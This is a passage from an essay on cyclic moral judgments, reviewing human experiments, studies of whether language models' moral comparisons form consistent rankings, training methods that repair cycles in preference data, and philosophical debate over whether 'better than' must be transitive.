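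Some invented figures show how such a rule can produce a cycle. A doctor can save one of three groups:

| Group | People | Years of life each would lose |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 20 |
| y | 15 | 17 |
| z | 22 | 14 |

The doctor saves the larger group if the harms differ by four years or less. Otherwise, she saves the people who would lose the most. She puts y ahead of x and z ahead of y because the harms differ by only three years in each pair. The harms in x and z differ by six years, so she puts x ahead of z, which completes the cycle.

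She has left out some information that she considers relevant, and neither repair puts it back. Her cycle isn't random error, because she would give the same answers next week, and she isn't torn between two principles. Minimal-edit repair, which counts reversals, gives a three-way tie. If she ranks the number of people above the size of the harm, principled repair gives z, y, x. If she ranks harm first, x stays ahead of z. Each of her other two verdicts is consistent with that, but together they complete the cycle, so the method of Medina and colleagues drops both and leaves y unranked.

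She would do better to count the three years she ignored. If she cares about the total years saved, the order is z (308 years), y (255), x (200). If she always helps those who would lose the most, the order is x, y, z. Either order removes the cycle, and the second changes two of her three verdicts.

This experiment is consistent with the one with 28 participants. The vignettes in the 28-person experiment violated different principles rather than forming a series of small steps along one scale, so participants had little opportunity to apply a similarity rule. Even people who use such a rule make cyclic judgments only if the options are spaced in the right way, so the share of people who use the rule is not the same as the share with cyclic judgments.

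### Trading soldiers for civilians

Guzmán and colleagues tested the consistency of moral judgments using options that allowed compromise. Participants read about a war that country A is certain to win. If A doesn't bomb country B's civilians, six million soldiers will die. If it kills four million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose an option in between, such as one in which two million civilians and three million soldiers die. The soldiers on both sides are conscripts, and B's rulers started the war against their civilians' will. In each of 21 scenarios, participants picked the combination of deaths that felt morally right. The scenarios differed in how many soldiers were at risk and how many of them each civilian death would save.

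The test of consistency was the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, from economics. Choosing an outcome reveals that a person ranks it at least as high as every other option. The axiom rules out chains of such choices that lead back to the start, unless every step could be a tie. It also assumes that saving more people of either kind is better.

Suppose a participant bombs as much as possible in the scenario above, which saves six million soldiers and no civilians. In a second scenario, with eight million soldiers and two million civilians, he refuses to bomb at all. His choices then imply the following:

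1. He ranks saving 6 million soldiers above saving 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians, which was on offer in the first scenario.
2. Saving 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians is better than saving 2 million civilians alone.
3. He ranks saving 2 million civilians above saving 8 million soldiers, which was on offer in the second scenario.
4. Saving 8 million soldiers is better than saving 6 million.

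That is a cycle. He killed civilians when each death saved one and a half soldiers, and refused when each would have saved four.

Guzmán and colleagues report that people's judgments satisfied the axiom and that many people chose compromises. The compromises count against a theory by Joshua Greene and others, in which an emotional alarm forbids harming the innocent and no other value can outweigh that alarm. If that were right, people would always choose one of the two extremes.

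They also count against the idea that people rank principles strictly. Someone who ranked sparing civilians strictly above saving soldiers would never bomb, and someone with the opposite ranking would always bomb as much as possible. A person who stops halfway is weighing the two, as a scoring model does. If the kidney judge is like that, principled repair requires a strict ranking that he may not have.

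The result is weaker evidence about whether his six verdicts would be consistent. Every option in the war dilemma consists of the same two quantities, and participants saw the possible answers side by side. But in the kidney case, the crash matters for one pair of patients and not for the others. Guzmán and colleagues think that people judge how right each solution is using weights they set for the situation at hand, which then fade. In one of their examples, a man with a sick brother wonders how many fish to steal from a neighbour, and he would probably give her welfare more weight if she had been generous to him. If each pair of patients is a new situation with its own weights, a judge could be consistent within every situation and still have a cycle across them.

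### Judgments that depend on how people are asked

The same person can also judge one pair of actions in opposite ways, depending on how a researcher asks the question. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants in total. The studies compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through some mechanism, to save a few. Participants judged the direct killing worse when they rated each action separately, but the indirect killing worse when they considered both together.

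Other tasks produced reversals too. In a matching task, people typically fill in a number that would make two options equally good. Participants favoured the direct killing more often in matching than when they chose between the actions or rated them. In some of the studies, the same person's judgments reversed between tasks, and susceptibility to these reversals correlated with scores for faith in intuition. Landy and colleagues think this supports the view that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, to suit the task.

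Separate ratings, like any scores, can never form a cycle, so a study that used only ratings would show none, however conflicted the participants were. A study that mixed ratings with direct comparisons could show contradictions that neither method produces alone. It would be hard to call either the rating or the comparison a slip, since each is what people tend to say when asked that way.

Other available options can also affect a choice. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) adapted an earlier experiment with gambles, asking people to choose among rescue plans after a disaster. With the numbers from one of the gambles, one plan might have a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people and another a 30 per cent chance of saving 33. A third plan, with a 40 per cent chance of saving 22, is plainly worse than the first, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the first two. Yet people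 chose each of the first two plans more often when the third was a worse version of that plan.

Each participant answered both versions, so the researchers could see individual people switch. The pattern was nearly identical to that in the original experiment with gambles, where people usually chose consistently but switched towards the better-looking plan in up to about a fifth of cases.

Hao and Lewis also tried scenarios with features that were not numerical and had no agreed order. The strength of the effect varied across these scenarios, partly because participants disagreed about which features were better.

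This inconsistency differs from a cycle because every choice was among three options, but it still matters for how to collect the kidney judge's verdicts. If he can see the whole waiting list while he compares A with D, his verdict may depend on who else is on it. Reversing the fewest verdicts would then add a second dependence on the other patients to the one already in the data.

### Putting the conflict in front of people

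Some experiments go a step further and look at what people do when two of their moral views pull apart. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, used two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway train is about to kill a group of people, and flipping a switch would save them at the cost of one life. In the Divert version, the switch sends the train towards a bystander. In the Drop version, it drops a person from a footbridge into the train's path. Three principles apply:

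| Principle | Divert | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: choose the best outcome | flip the switch | flip the switch |
| Action principle: never actively cause harm | do nothing | do nothing |
| Intention principle: never harm someone as a means | flip the switch | do nothing |

When people consider the cases separately, most approve of flipping the switch in Divert and disapprove of acting in Drop. The intention principle supports both verdicts, so people could hold both consistently. But when participants considered the two cases together, they rejected the intention principle. Some moved to utilitarianism and others to the action principle, so Barak-Corren and colleagues warn that joint evaluation may polarise people.

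Neither repair describes this very well. Keeping both verdicts would have required no changes, so people who wanted to change as little as possible had no reason to revise either one. Those who did revise each gave up one verdict, but they disagreed about which. They seem to have wanted a principle they could state and defend. Barak-Corren and colleagues expected this from earlier research on joint evaluation, much of it about money. For example, people who see two job offers separately tend to rate one that pays them and similar candidates $75,000 above one that pays them $85,000 and the others $95,000, but they tend to prefer the higher salary when they see the offers together.

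In further studies, participants who had to choose between two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive. This fits what Landy and colleagues found when people considered two killings together. Pairwise comparison may itself push people towards counting lives. If so, a model trained on such comparisons would learn that tendency too.

Barak-Corren and colleagues mention two earlier findings that complicate principled repair. In one study, a large majority of people couldn't justify judging the footbridge and trolley cases differently. Someone who can't say which principle a verdict rests on can't use a ranking of principles to decide whether to give up that verdict. In other studies, people found diverting the train less acceptable if they had first considered pushing someone off the bridge. They seem to have adjusted the later verdict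 to match the earlier one. If people revise cycles in the same way, the verdict they give up will depend on the order of the questions, just as outcomes depend on the order of cases when courts decide property disputes one at a time.

People sometimes change the principle and keep the verdict. In 2015, Horne, Powell and Hummel gave participants a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it wrong to do what would produce the best outcome. Participants had strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle that implied the opposite. After judging the dilemma, they endorsed the principle less, and the change lasted several hours. A strict ranking of principles doesn't allow this kind of revision, because a single verdict can never count against the top principle. The revision is closer to what a judge does when he decides he never meant a principle to apply so broadly.

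Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer use an argumentative task to find out which of several conflicting moral views a person holds on reflection. Such a task could help distinguish verdicts that people would defend from those they would drop as soon as they were questioned.

None of these studies showed people a cycle in their own moral judgments and recorded which judgment they gave up. The trolley experiments come closest, but they involve two verdicts that one principle can reconcile, and no principle can reconcile the judgments in a cycle.

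An experiment on this would need more than three options. Reversing any one of the three verdicts in a simple cycle repairs it, so a participant's choice wouldn't show whether they were trying to change as little as possible. The case of the four kidney patients would work better, because someone who reverses the fewest verdicts has to give up D over A, while someone who puts wrongdoing above locality has to keep that verdict and give up two others.

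Participants would have to state their reasons before they saw the cycle, since they might otherwise invent a principle to justify their choice of which verdict to drop. A control group would have to answer the same questions again without seeing the cycle. Boerstler and colleagues' participants sometimes changed their answers when nobody had pointed out a conflict, and without a control group an experimenter could easily mistake such changes for repair.

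## Language models: whether their choices form a ranking, and how training repairs them

Language models should make it easier to find out whether something that learns from cyclic judgments makes a minimal-edit repair, a principled repair, or neither. Researchers can retrain a model on a repaired set of judgments, which they can't do with a person. They can also read off how strongly a model favors each answer, whereas a psychologist has to ask a person the same question repeatedly.

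### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues asked five models to make moral comparisons between January and April 2026. They used the seven principles from the experiment with 28 people and six short descriptions of someone violating each principle, ranging from severe to mild. Each of the six severity levels has seven violations and therefore 21 pairs. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, which gives 12 sets of 21 choices per model.

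Wasson and colleagues asked the model which situation was morally worse and told it to answer only "1" or "2". A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the model picked. If "1" had a probability of 0.8, they counted the model as choosing the first situation 80 per cent of the time.

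They then checked which sets fitted the weak utility model, its strict version (at least nine choices in ten follow one ranking) and the random utility model:

| Model | Weak utility | Strict version | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

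A set fits the weak utility model if the more likely answers form a ranking. If the more likely answer on each pair were random, only about one set in 400 would fit, so the 36 out of 60 that do suggest real order. The strict version shows that this order is usually faint. The poor fit of the random utility model suggests a different fault, such as a language model being certain in choosing A over B and B over C but undecided between A and C.

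Most of the 24 sets that failed the weak utility test failed narrowly. Wasson and colleagues list the three-option cycles in each set. Fifteen sets have only one, so counting reversals leaves three repairs tied. Four more have the same structure as the kidney judge's verdicts, with one verdict that belongs to every cycle. Weighting verdicts by their choice probabilities could break the ties.

GPT-5.2 produced only one cycle, which recurred when the order of the situations was swapped. It involves a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek also has a cycle among these three situations in both orders. Since both models repeated their cycles after the swap, the cycles probably aren't random errors, although one of the three choices may have been close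 to even.

Elsewhere the swap made a great difference, although the order of the situations on the page is morally irrelevant. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, it changed the ranking, or the list of violations if there was no ranking. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm ranked as the worst violation, but it fell to second from last when the same pairs were presented the other way round.

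A preference for one position can look like a moral ranking. Suppose a researcher lists the principles and, in each pair, always puts the one listed earlier in the first position. A model that always answered "1" would then rank the principles in the order of the list, and in reverse order if the positions were swapped. Both rankings would pass the strictest transitivity test, even though the model's answers didn't depend on the situations.

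### What pooling does

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, four of the five models fitted both the weak utility model and the random utility model. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as did most of the 28 people. Gemini's averages fitted the random utility model, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

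The mathematics explains part of this. A mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings, so averaging sets that fit the random utility model always gives another set that fits. Averaging sets that don't fit can also produce one that does, because opposite departures cancel. The weak utility model has no such protection, and averaging can create a cycle from two consistent sets:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Likelier answers |
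|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | x, y, z |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | y, z, x |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | a cycle |

Something like this may have happened to Llama 4, the fifth model. Its averages contain eleven three-option cycles, but none of its separate sets contains more than five.

Wasson and colleagues state that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate sets. But in their results, GPT-5.2 gave its pooled ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders. No separate set from DeepSeek, Grok or Gemini has that model's pooled ranking. Pooling is therefore a repair made by the researcher's arithmetic, not by the model, and a user who asks the model one question gets the unpooled answer.

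The pooled ranking may not be a ranking of principles either. Survey respondents had rated the physical harms as worse than the acts of disloyalty at every level of severity. A model that responded only to how bad each act was would also put physical harm above disloyalty.

The experiment in which all 28 human participants fitted both models pooled their answers too, so the comparable figure for language models is four out of five.

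### Answers without reasoning

Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models because they needed to read the answer from the first token. They also had to leave out models whose probabilities they couldn't access, such as Anthropic's Claude. Their results therefore describe immediate answers, and a model that reasons in writing before answering might be more or less consistent.

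Older evidence suggests that step-by-step reasoning could make models' choices less consistent. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ten models compare summaries of a text, compare search results and judge the order of events. They measured how often a model's choices among five randomly chosen items formed no cycle. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this figure in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. For GPT-3.5 comparing summaries, for example, it fell from 82.5 to 63.3 per cent.

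They guess that the written reasoning brings different standards into different comparisons. The kidney judge's cycle arose this way, when he considered waiting time in one pair and a crash in another. But they also found that models that repeated their own answers more often were more transitive, as one would expect if many cycles come from chance. None of the ten models was trained to reason at length, as later models are, and none of the tasks was moral, so we don't yet know whether reasoning makes moral choices more cyclic.

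### Deleting cycles before training

Developers often use a language model in place of human judges to compare another model's answers, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, propose a way to remove cycles from such a judge's comparisons before they affect the training. They call it Topological Consensus Rewards, or TCR:

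1. The model in training writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge compares every pair of answers. A tie produces no arrow.
3. The greedy method of Eades and colleagues puts the answers in order, and TCR deletes each arrow that points backwards.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

TCR is minimal-edit repair with an approximate search, except that it deletes verdicts instead of reversing them. If the kidney judge's patients were answers, A and B would start with a reward of 1 each, and C and D with −1. If the greedy method picks A first, TCR deletes the verdict for D over A, and the rewards for A, B, C and D become 2, 1, −1 and −2. D was tied with C for last place and is now last alone.

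Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often judges produce cycles on RewardBench 2, a set of questions, each with one good answer and three worse ones. Across five judge models, the share of cases with at least one cycle among the four answers ranged from 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. Random verdicts without ties would produce a cycle in 62.5 per cent of cases, so these judges are quite consistent.

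Language models are more consistent than they are accurate. With the prompt used in the main experiments, the judge, Qwen3-32B, produced cycles in 6.7 per cent of cases and chose the wrong answer in 14.3 per cent of comparisons. If its choices followed a true ranking except for independent errors at that rate on every pair, about a third of the groups of four would contain a cycle. An error rate of a little over 2 per cent would explain the cycles it did produce. Many of its mistakes must therefore be consistent with one another, or fall on close pairs where an error rarely creates a cycle. Removing cycles can't correct those mistakes.

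A judge that produces fewer cycles can be less accurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge, and the one with the fewest cycles (2.3 per cent) was the least accurate, at 76.8 per cent. That prompt led the judge to declare more ties, which can't form cycles.

To see whether TCR helps, they used it to train Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user requests and compared it with other ways of turning the same kind of comparisons into rewards. The scores come from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and the margins are standard deviations over five training runs:

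| Treatment of the comparisons | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Share of comparisons won, no repair | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Conflicting arrows reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR scored highest, but several of the error margins overlap. Its lead of 1.3 points over no repair is about twice the standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance with five runs each. Its lead over HodgeRank is well within the noise. TCR also scored highest on two other benchmarks, but it scored slightly below the method without repair on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

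A lead of 1.3 points is also not strong evidence for the repair because two nearly identical sets of rewards led to results 0.9 points apart. Those rewards were HodgeRank's standard scores and the share of comparisons won, which match whenever there are no ties, with or without cycles. TCR's rewards also match the share of wins, once both are put on a common scale, when a group of answers contains no cycles or ties, because TCR then deletes nothing.

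Liu, Zhang and colleagues take the low score for reversal as a sign that cycles come from uncertainty rather than mistaken beliefs, since reversing a doubtful verdict is a stronger claim than deleting it. This is a sensible argument for deletion, but the scores for reversal and for no repair are too close to support it.

Their theory treats cycles as noise. In simulations with eight to twelve answers, 85.2 per cent of the arrows that the greedy method removed were errors, compared with about 20 per cent of all arrows. But the simulations assume a true ranking and independent errors, the same assumptions under which D over A had a 65 per cent chance of being wrong in the kidney case. The paper concedes that if an answer can be better in one respect and worse in another, a cycle may be genuine and TCR may discard valid verdicts. This may well have happened in the main experiments, where the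 judge had to weigh five criteria, from factual accuracy to engagement with the user. None of the benchmarks tests moral judgment.

### Giving up the doubtful and the unusual

Other methods use the model's confidence to decide which verdicts to discard. *ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) has a model compare its own answers and records its confidence in each comparison. The algorithm keeps the most confident verdicts and marks the least confident verdict in each cycle it finds as mistaken. It then trains the model on the other verdicts in those cycles. For example, if the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and is least confident in the last verdict, it would be trained on the first two in the hope that it will come to prefer x to z without being trained on that comparison.

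This resembles ranked pairs, with confidence instead of majorities. The kidney judge's verdict for D over A would survive if each cycle contained a verdict the model was less sure about. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody has validated the assumption that confident preferences are more reliable. Even if they are, confidence does not measure how important a principle is.

The training reduced cycles but left most of them in place. The researchers tested two small models on four data sets and counted the prompts for which a model's preferences contained a contradiction:

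| Data set | Llama 2, before and after | Vicuna, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 13.3% → 10.4% | 30.6% → 18.9% |
| Following instructions | 17.5% → 14.3% | 26.6% → 15.3% |
| Film reviews | 22.1% → 19.7% | 32.8% → 26.6% |
| Summaries | 14.7% → 12.0% | 19.8% → 14.3% |

These answers also supplied the training data, so a consistent training set does not guarantee a consistent model even on familiar material. The models' behaviour did improve. On one set of harmful requests, the share of Llama 2's replies that counted as safe rose from 65.8 to 90.0 per cent. Training it on its most confident verdicts, without any attention to cycles, achieved most of that gain, raising the share to 86.0 per cent.

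The REPAIR method in *Aligning with Logic* takes human comparisons and ranks the options by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons each option was in. It then replaces the original verdicts with the ones that follow from the ranking. When every pair has been judged, this gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry model, so in the kidney case it would reverse the verdict for D over A. If tied options count as unranked, the verdicts for A over B and C over D would disappear.

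Liu, Guo and colleagues tested REPAIR on people's comparisons of summaries. These were almost free of cycles to begin with, so they flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random. They then trained one copy of Llama 3 on the damaged data and another on the repaired data:

| Model | Agrees with people | Groups of five without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained on damaged data | 70.3% | 91.9% |
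| Trained on repaired data | 70.1% | 95.4% |

Ordinary training on the damaged data removed more than half of the cycles. Repairing the data first removed some more but didn't bring the model closer to people's judgments. The extra consistency may come from the larger number of comparisons rather than the repair itself, because REPAIR also more than doubled them, from 14,800 to 30,900.

A more ambitious method tries to do without human verdicts altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization. It looks for labels that a pretrained model (one that has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training) finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

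score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts from a few random labels, often eight, and adds or changes one label at a time. Whenever two labels contradict each other, it picks the consistent pair with the highest score. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

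For comparisons, a contradiction means "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A". A three-option cycle contains no such pair, so the second part of the score doesn't penalise it. The first part may still penalise a cycle if one of its verdicts is hard to predict from the other labels. Wen and colleagues want the labels to reflect a single concept, which seems close to principled repair, but their method would favour the concept that makes the most labels predictable. It could therefore favour a common principle over a rare one, however important the rare one is. For example, if a judge treats a wrong done to a victim as decisive, the method might drop that verdict from a data set with only one crash but keep it in a data set with hundreds.

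The method did well where the pretrained model had already learned the relevant concept. It matched training on correct labels for truthfulness and mathematical correctness, and it beat training on crowdsourced labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. To show where it fails, Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. It would probably also fail with a moral principle peculiar to one person or community.

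*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the method to ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments that includes sections on duty and justice. Here the method produces the model's own verdicts rather than repairing someone else's. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this kind of training can improve accuracy. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours and argues that maximising it keeps the result close to the pretrained model, which is a good starting assumption because it draws on so much data. When moral principles conflict, the one the model overrides would then depend largely on its pretraining text.

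None of these four methods ranks principles, and each treats the kidney judge's disputed verdict differently:

| Method | What it gives up | D over A |
|---|---|---|
| TCR | about as few verdicts as possible | deleted, unless a tie in the greedy method goes the other way |
| ContraSolver | the least confident verdict in a cycle | kept if each cycle has a less confident verdict |
| REPAIR | verdicts that contradict the order by wins | reversed |
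| Internal Coherence Maximization | labels that are hard to predict from the others | kept if similar cases are common enough |

### An experiment that would tell the repairs apart

Knowing what a method does to the data isn't enough to tell what a model learns from it. To find out which repair a trained model carries out, researchers have to test it on a pair that was missing from the training data and for which the two repairs give different answers.

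The kidney case needs some changes for this. Suppose B and C are patients of a north clinic, D and a new patient, F, are patients of a south clinic, and A belongs to neither. The judge puts north-clinic patients before south-clinic patients. Waiting times at the south clinic can be compared only with each other. As before, A's drunk driving injured D.

| Principle | Judgments |
|---|---|
| longer wait first | A over B, A over C, B over C, F over D |
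| north clinic before south | B over D, C over D, B over F, C over F |
| a wrongdoer does not go before his victim | D over A |

The training data leave out the comparison between A and F, which no principle settles directly. Minimal-edit repair reverses D over A and gives the ranking A, B, C, F, D, so A comes before F. Principled repair keeps D over A unless wrongdoing is the lowest principle. When it keeps D over A, it also puts F before A, because F comes before D. This holds whichever of the other principles is lower.

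The experimenter would create several hundred groups like this one, with different people and details, and separately vary the strength of the principle about wrongdoing and how often D over A appears, for example once or ten times per group. To vary the principle's strength, the experimenter would add cases in which wrongdoing conflicts directly with each of the other principles, such as a north-clinic driver and his south-clinic victim. The victim would always win these conflicts in one version of the data and the driver would always win them in the other, with the same number of added cases in both.

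| | Victims win the conflicts | Drivers win the conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| D over A appears once | minimal-edit: A; principled: F | both: A |
| D over A appears ten times | both: F | minimal-edit: F; principled: A |

The repairs give different answers in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A model that follows the number of repetitions will answer A in the first and F in the second, while one that follows the strength of the principle will answer F and then A. The repairs give the same answer in each of the other two cells, so a wrong answer there would suggest that the model hadn't learned the data properly.

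A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each patient gives the same answers as minimal-edit repair in all four cells. The two methods differ when D over A appears exactly three times. Keeping D over A then requires reversing only A over B and A over C, so minimal-edit repair puts F before A. The fitted scores still put A before F, with a probability of about 54 per cent. This difference is too small to test easily, but an experimenter could try several numbers of copies to look for one that is easier to test.

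The test should cover all ten pairs in each group, in both presentation orders, and record first whether the answers form a ranking. The answer about A and F isn't enough by itself. A model could put F before A and still repeat every verdict it was trained on, including A over B and B over F, which would create a new cycle and repair nothing. Running the test with reasoning on and off would also address the question Wasson and colleagues had to leave open.

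Pretrained models already favor some judgments about drunk drivers, and this bias could determine the outcome. The experimenter could measure the bias with a control model trained on the same data without the D over A judgment. Repeating the experiment with invented rules about invented objects would also help, because the pretrained model has no existing bias about which of those rules matters more.

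None of the studies described so far runs this experiment. *Aligning with Logic* comes closest, because it adds contradictions to the data and then tests the trained model. But it adds them by flipping labels at random, and random flips follow no principle, so the study can't show whether a model would give up a weak principle before a strong one. The General Preference Model study built cycles from conflicting criteria, but it tested only whether a model could reproduce those preferences, not how it would decide unseen comparisons.

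## Whether either repair is a moral improvement

An experiment like the one with the two clinics could show which repair a model has learned, but not whether the model's judgments have improved. Improvement could mean that the judgments are consistent, that they are closer to what the judge would endorse after careful thought, or that they are closer to the moral truth, if there is one. A repair can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the other two.

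Consistency is the easiest to achieve. Both repairs remove every cycle, although Medina and colleagues' method sometimes leaves options unranked. But all 24 possible rankings of the four kidney patients are consistent, including D, C, B, A, which contradicts five of the judge's six verdicts.

Making judgments consistent can make them less accurate. For example, a judge may rank x over y, y over z, and z over x. If there is a true ranking, every ranking was equally plausible beforehand, and the judge gets each pair wrong with probability 0.2, then either one or two of the three verdicts are wrong, and one is four times as likely as two. An average of 1.8 verdicts are therefore right, so each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the judge reverses one at random, the new verdict has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and the average number of correct verdicts falls to 1.6.

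Reversing a verdict improves accuracy on average only if that verdict is more likely wrong than right. Under the same assumptions, D over A in the kidney case meets this condition, with a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. In a plain cycle, no verdict is more likely wrong than right, so although the judge knows that at least one is mistaken, he needs evidence against a particular one.

### Does betterness have to be transitive?

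That calculation took for granted that the truth is a ranking. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny this, mainly because of what Temkin calls spectrum arguments. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets out one of Rachels's examples. It compares 26 lives of equal length, neutral apart from the pain they contain:

| Life | Pain | Duration in years |
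|---|---|---|
| 1 | excruciating agony | 1 |
| 2 | slightly less intense | 2 |
| 3 | slightly less intense again | 4 |
| … | … | … |
| 25 | mild | 16,777,216 |
| 26 | slightly milder, like a hangnail | 33,554,432 |

To many people, each life seems better than the next, because doubling the duration matters more than a slight drop in intensity. Yet life 26 seems better than life 1. If all 26 verdicts are true, the betterness relation itself is cyclic.

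The chain produces a cycle only if it reaches mild pain in a finite number of steps. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses an objection by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, who compare the general argument to Achilles chasing the tortoise. If the drops in intensity keep shrinking, the chain may never reach mild pain. A fixed list of 26 lives avoids this problem.

*Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014) contrasts two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. On the Essentially Comparative View, it also depends on the alternative, so duration might matter a lot when comparing neighbours on the list and much less when comparing agony with a hangnail. The kidney judge treats the crash this way, counting it only when comparing A with D.

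The Essentially Comparative View allows cycles but doesn't imply that any exist. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the view gives intransitivity very limited support. If the kidney judge didn't care about locality and put D ahead of all three other patients, the crash would still matter only when comparing A with D, but his verdicts would form a ranking.

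The philosopher John Broome takes transitivity to be part of the logic of comparatives. On his view, someone who calls x taller than y and y taller than z, but denies that x is taller than z, has misunderstood the word "taller", and "better" works the same way. Temkin grants that one sense of "better" is transitive by definition, but thinks that another sense, which matters for what we should choose, need not be. Broome's point about the word therefore can't settle whether the relation Temkin has in mind is cyclic.

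Critics can also compare groups of lives. Thirteen people could each get one of the odd-numbered lives, or each get one of the even-numbered lives. Life 1 is better than life 2, life 3 is better than life 4, and so on, so the odd group seems better. But life 2 is also better than life 3, life 4 is better than life 5, and so on up to life 26, which is better than life 1. So the even group seems better too, and the two groups can't each be better than the other. Temkin could answer that a group made of better parts isn't always better overall, but that means giving up another principle that most people find obvious.

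Nebel's own argument doesn't rely on transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life on the list, or more if balancing a year of agony takes more, so that the first life is neutral overall. The fourth life, with eight years of pain close to agony, is surely bad. Anything worse than something bad is also bad, and each life seems worse than the one before, so every life from the fourth to the last is bad. But the first life seems worse than the last, so it is bad too, although Nebel chose the ecstasy to make it neutral.

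If anything worse than a bad thing is also bad, then the options in a cycle are either all bad or all not bad. Nebel constructs another spectrum that starts with a clearly bad life and ends with a clearly good one. Anyone who accepts its cycle has to deny this principle or conclude that nothing is good or bad. Nebel finds it easier to reject the verdicts that make up the cycle.

This argument is strong against spectrum cycles but weak against the kidney judge's cycle. He can say that giving the kidney to any of the four patients would be a good thing to do, in which case Nebel's principles allow his cycle. If Temkin is right about such cases, all six of the judge's verdicts could be true, and any repair would replace at least one truth with a falsehood.

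### What a money pump proves

Acting on cyclic judgments can also be wasteful. Suppose the judge has allocated the kidney to A. He thinks D should have it instead, so he accepts an hour's delay to change the paperwork. He then accepts another hour to reassign it from D to B, and a third to reassign it from B back to A. A gets the kidney after all, three hours later. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the usual example involves someone who pays a small fee for each trade.

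The judge could avoid this by thinking ahead. If he knows that he would move the kidney from B back to A, he can stop at D. But *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a sequence of offers that works against people with foresight. In kidney terms, it goes like this:

1. Give the kidney to A now, with an hour's delay, or go on.
2. Give it to B, or go on.
3. Choose between D and A.

At the third step, the judge would choose D over A. Going on at the second step would therefore lead to D, and he prefers B to D, so he would choose B. Going on at the first step would therefore lead to B, and he prefers A to B even with the delay. So he accepts the delay, although he could have gone on twice and then given A the kidney without it.

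He could escape by making a plan and sticking to it, even when he would rather do something else at the last step. *Money Pump with Foresight* considers this strategy, called resolute choice, and questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects resolute choice. Its own argument assumes that the rational choice at each step depends only on the options still open, which a resolute person denies.

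Another version of the argument needs no sequence of trades, since someone with cyclic preferences seems unable to settle on any option when all three are available. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that this assumes preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among three, which they may not. The judge could put D ahead of A when only those two need a kidney, but not when B needs it as well.

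Even a successful money pump supports only the claim about consistency. It concerns the structure of the preferences, so it gives no reason to drop one verdict rather than another. Any ranking protects the judge from the pump, including D, C, B, A. And a kidney can be transplanted only once, so nobody can take him through the cycle of choices after the operation.

### Breaking a spectrum cycle

Both repairs handle spectrum cases badly. If someone has compared only neighbouring lives and the two ends, the 26 verdicts form one long cycle. Reversing any one verdict breaks the cycle, so minimal-edit repair has 26 equally small solutions.

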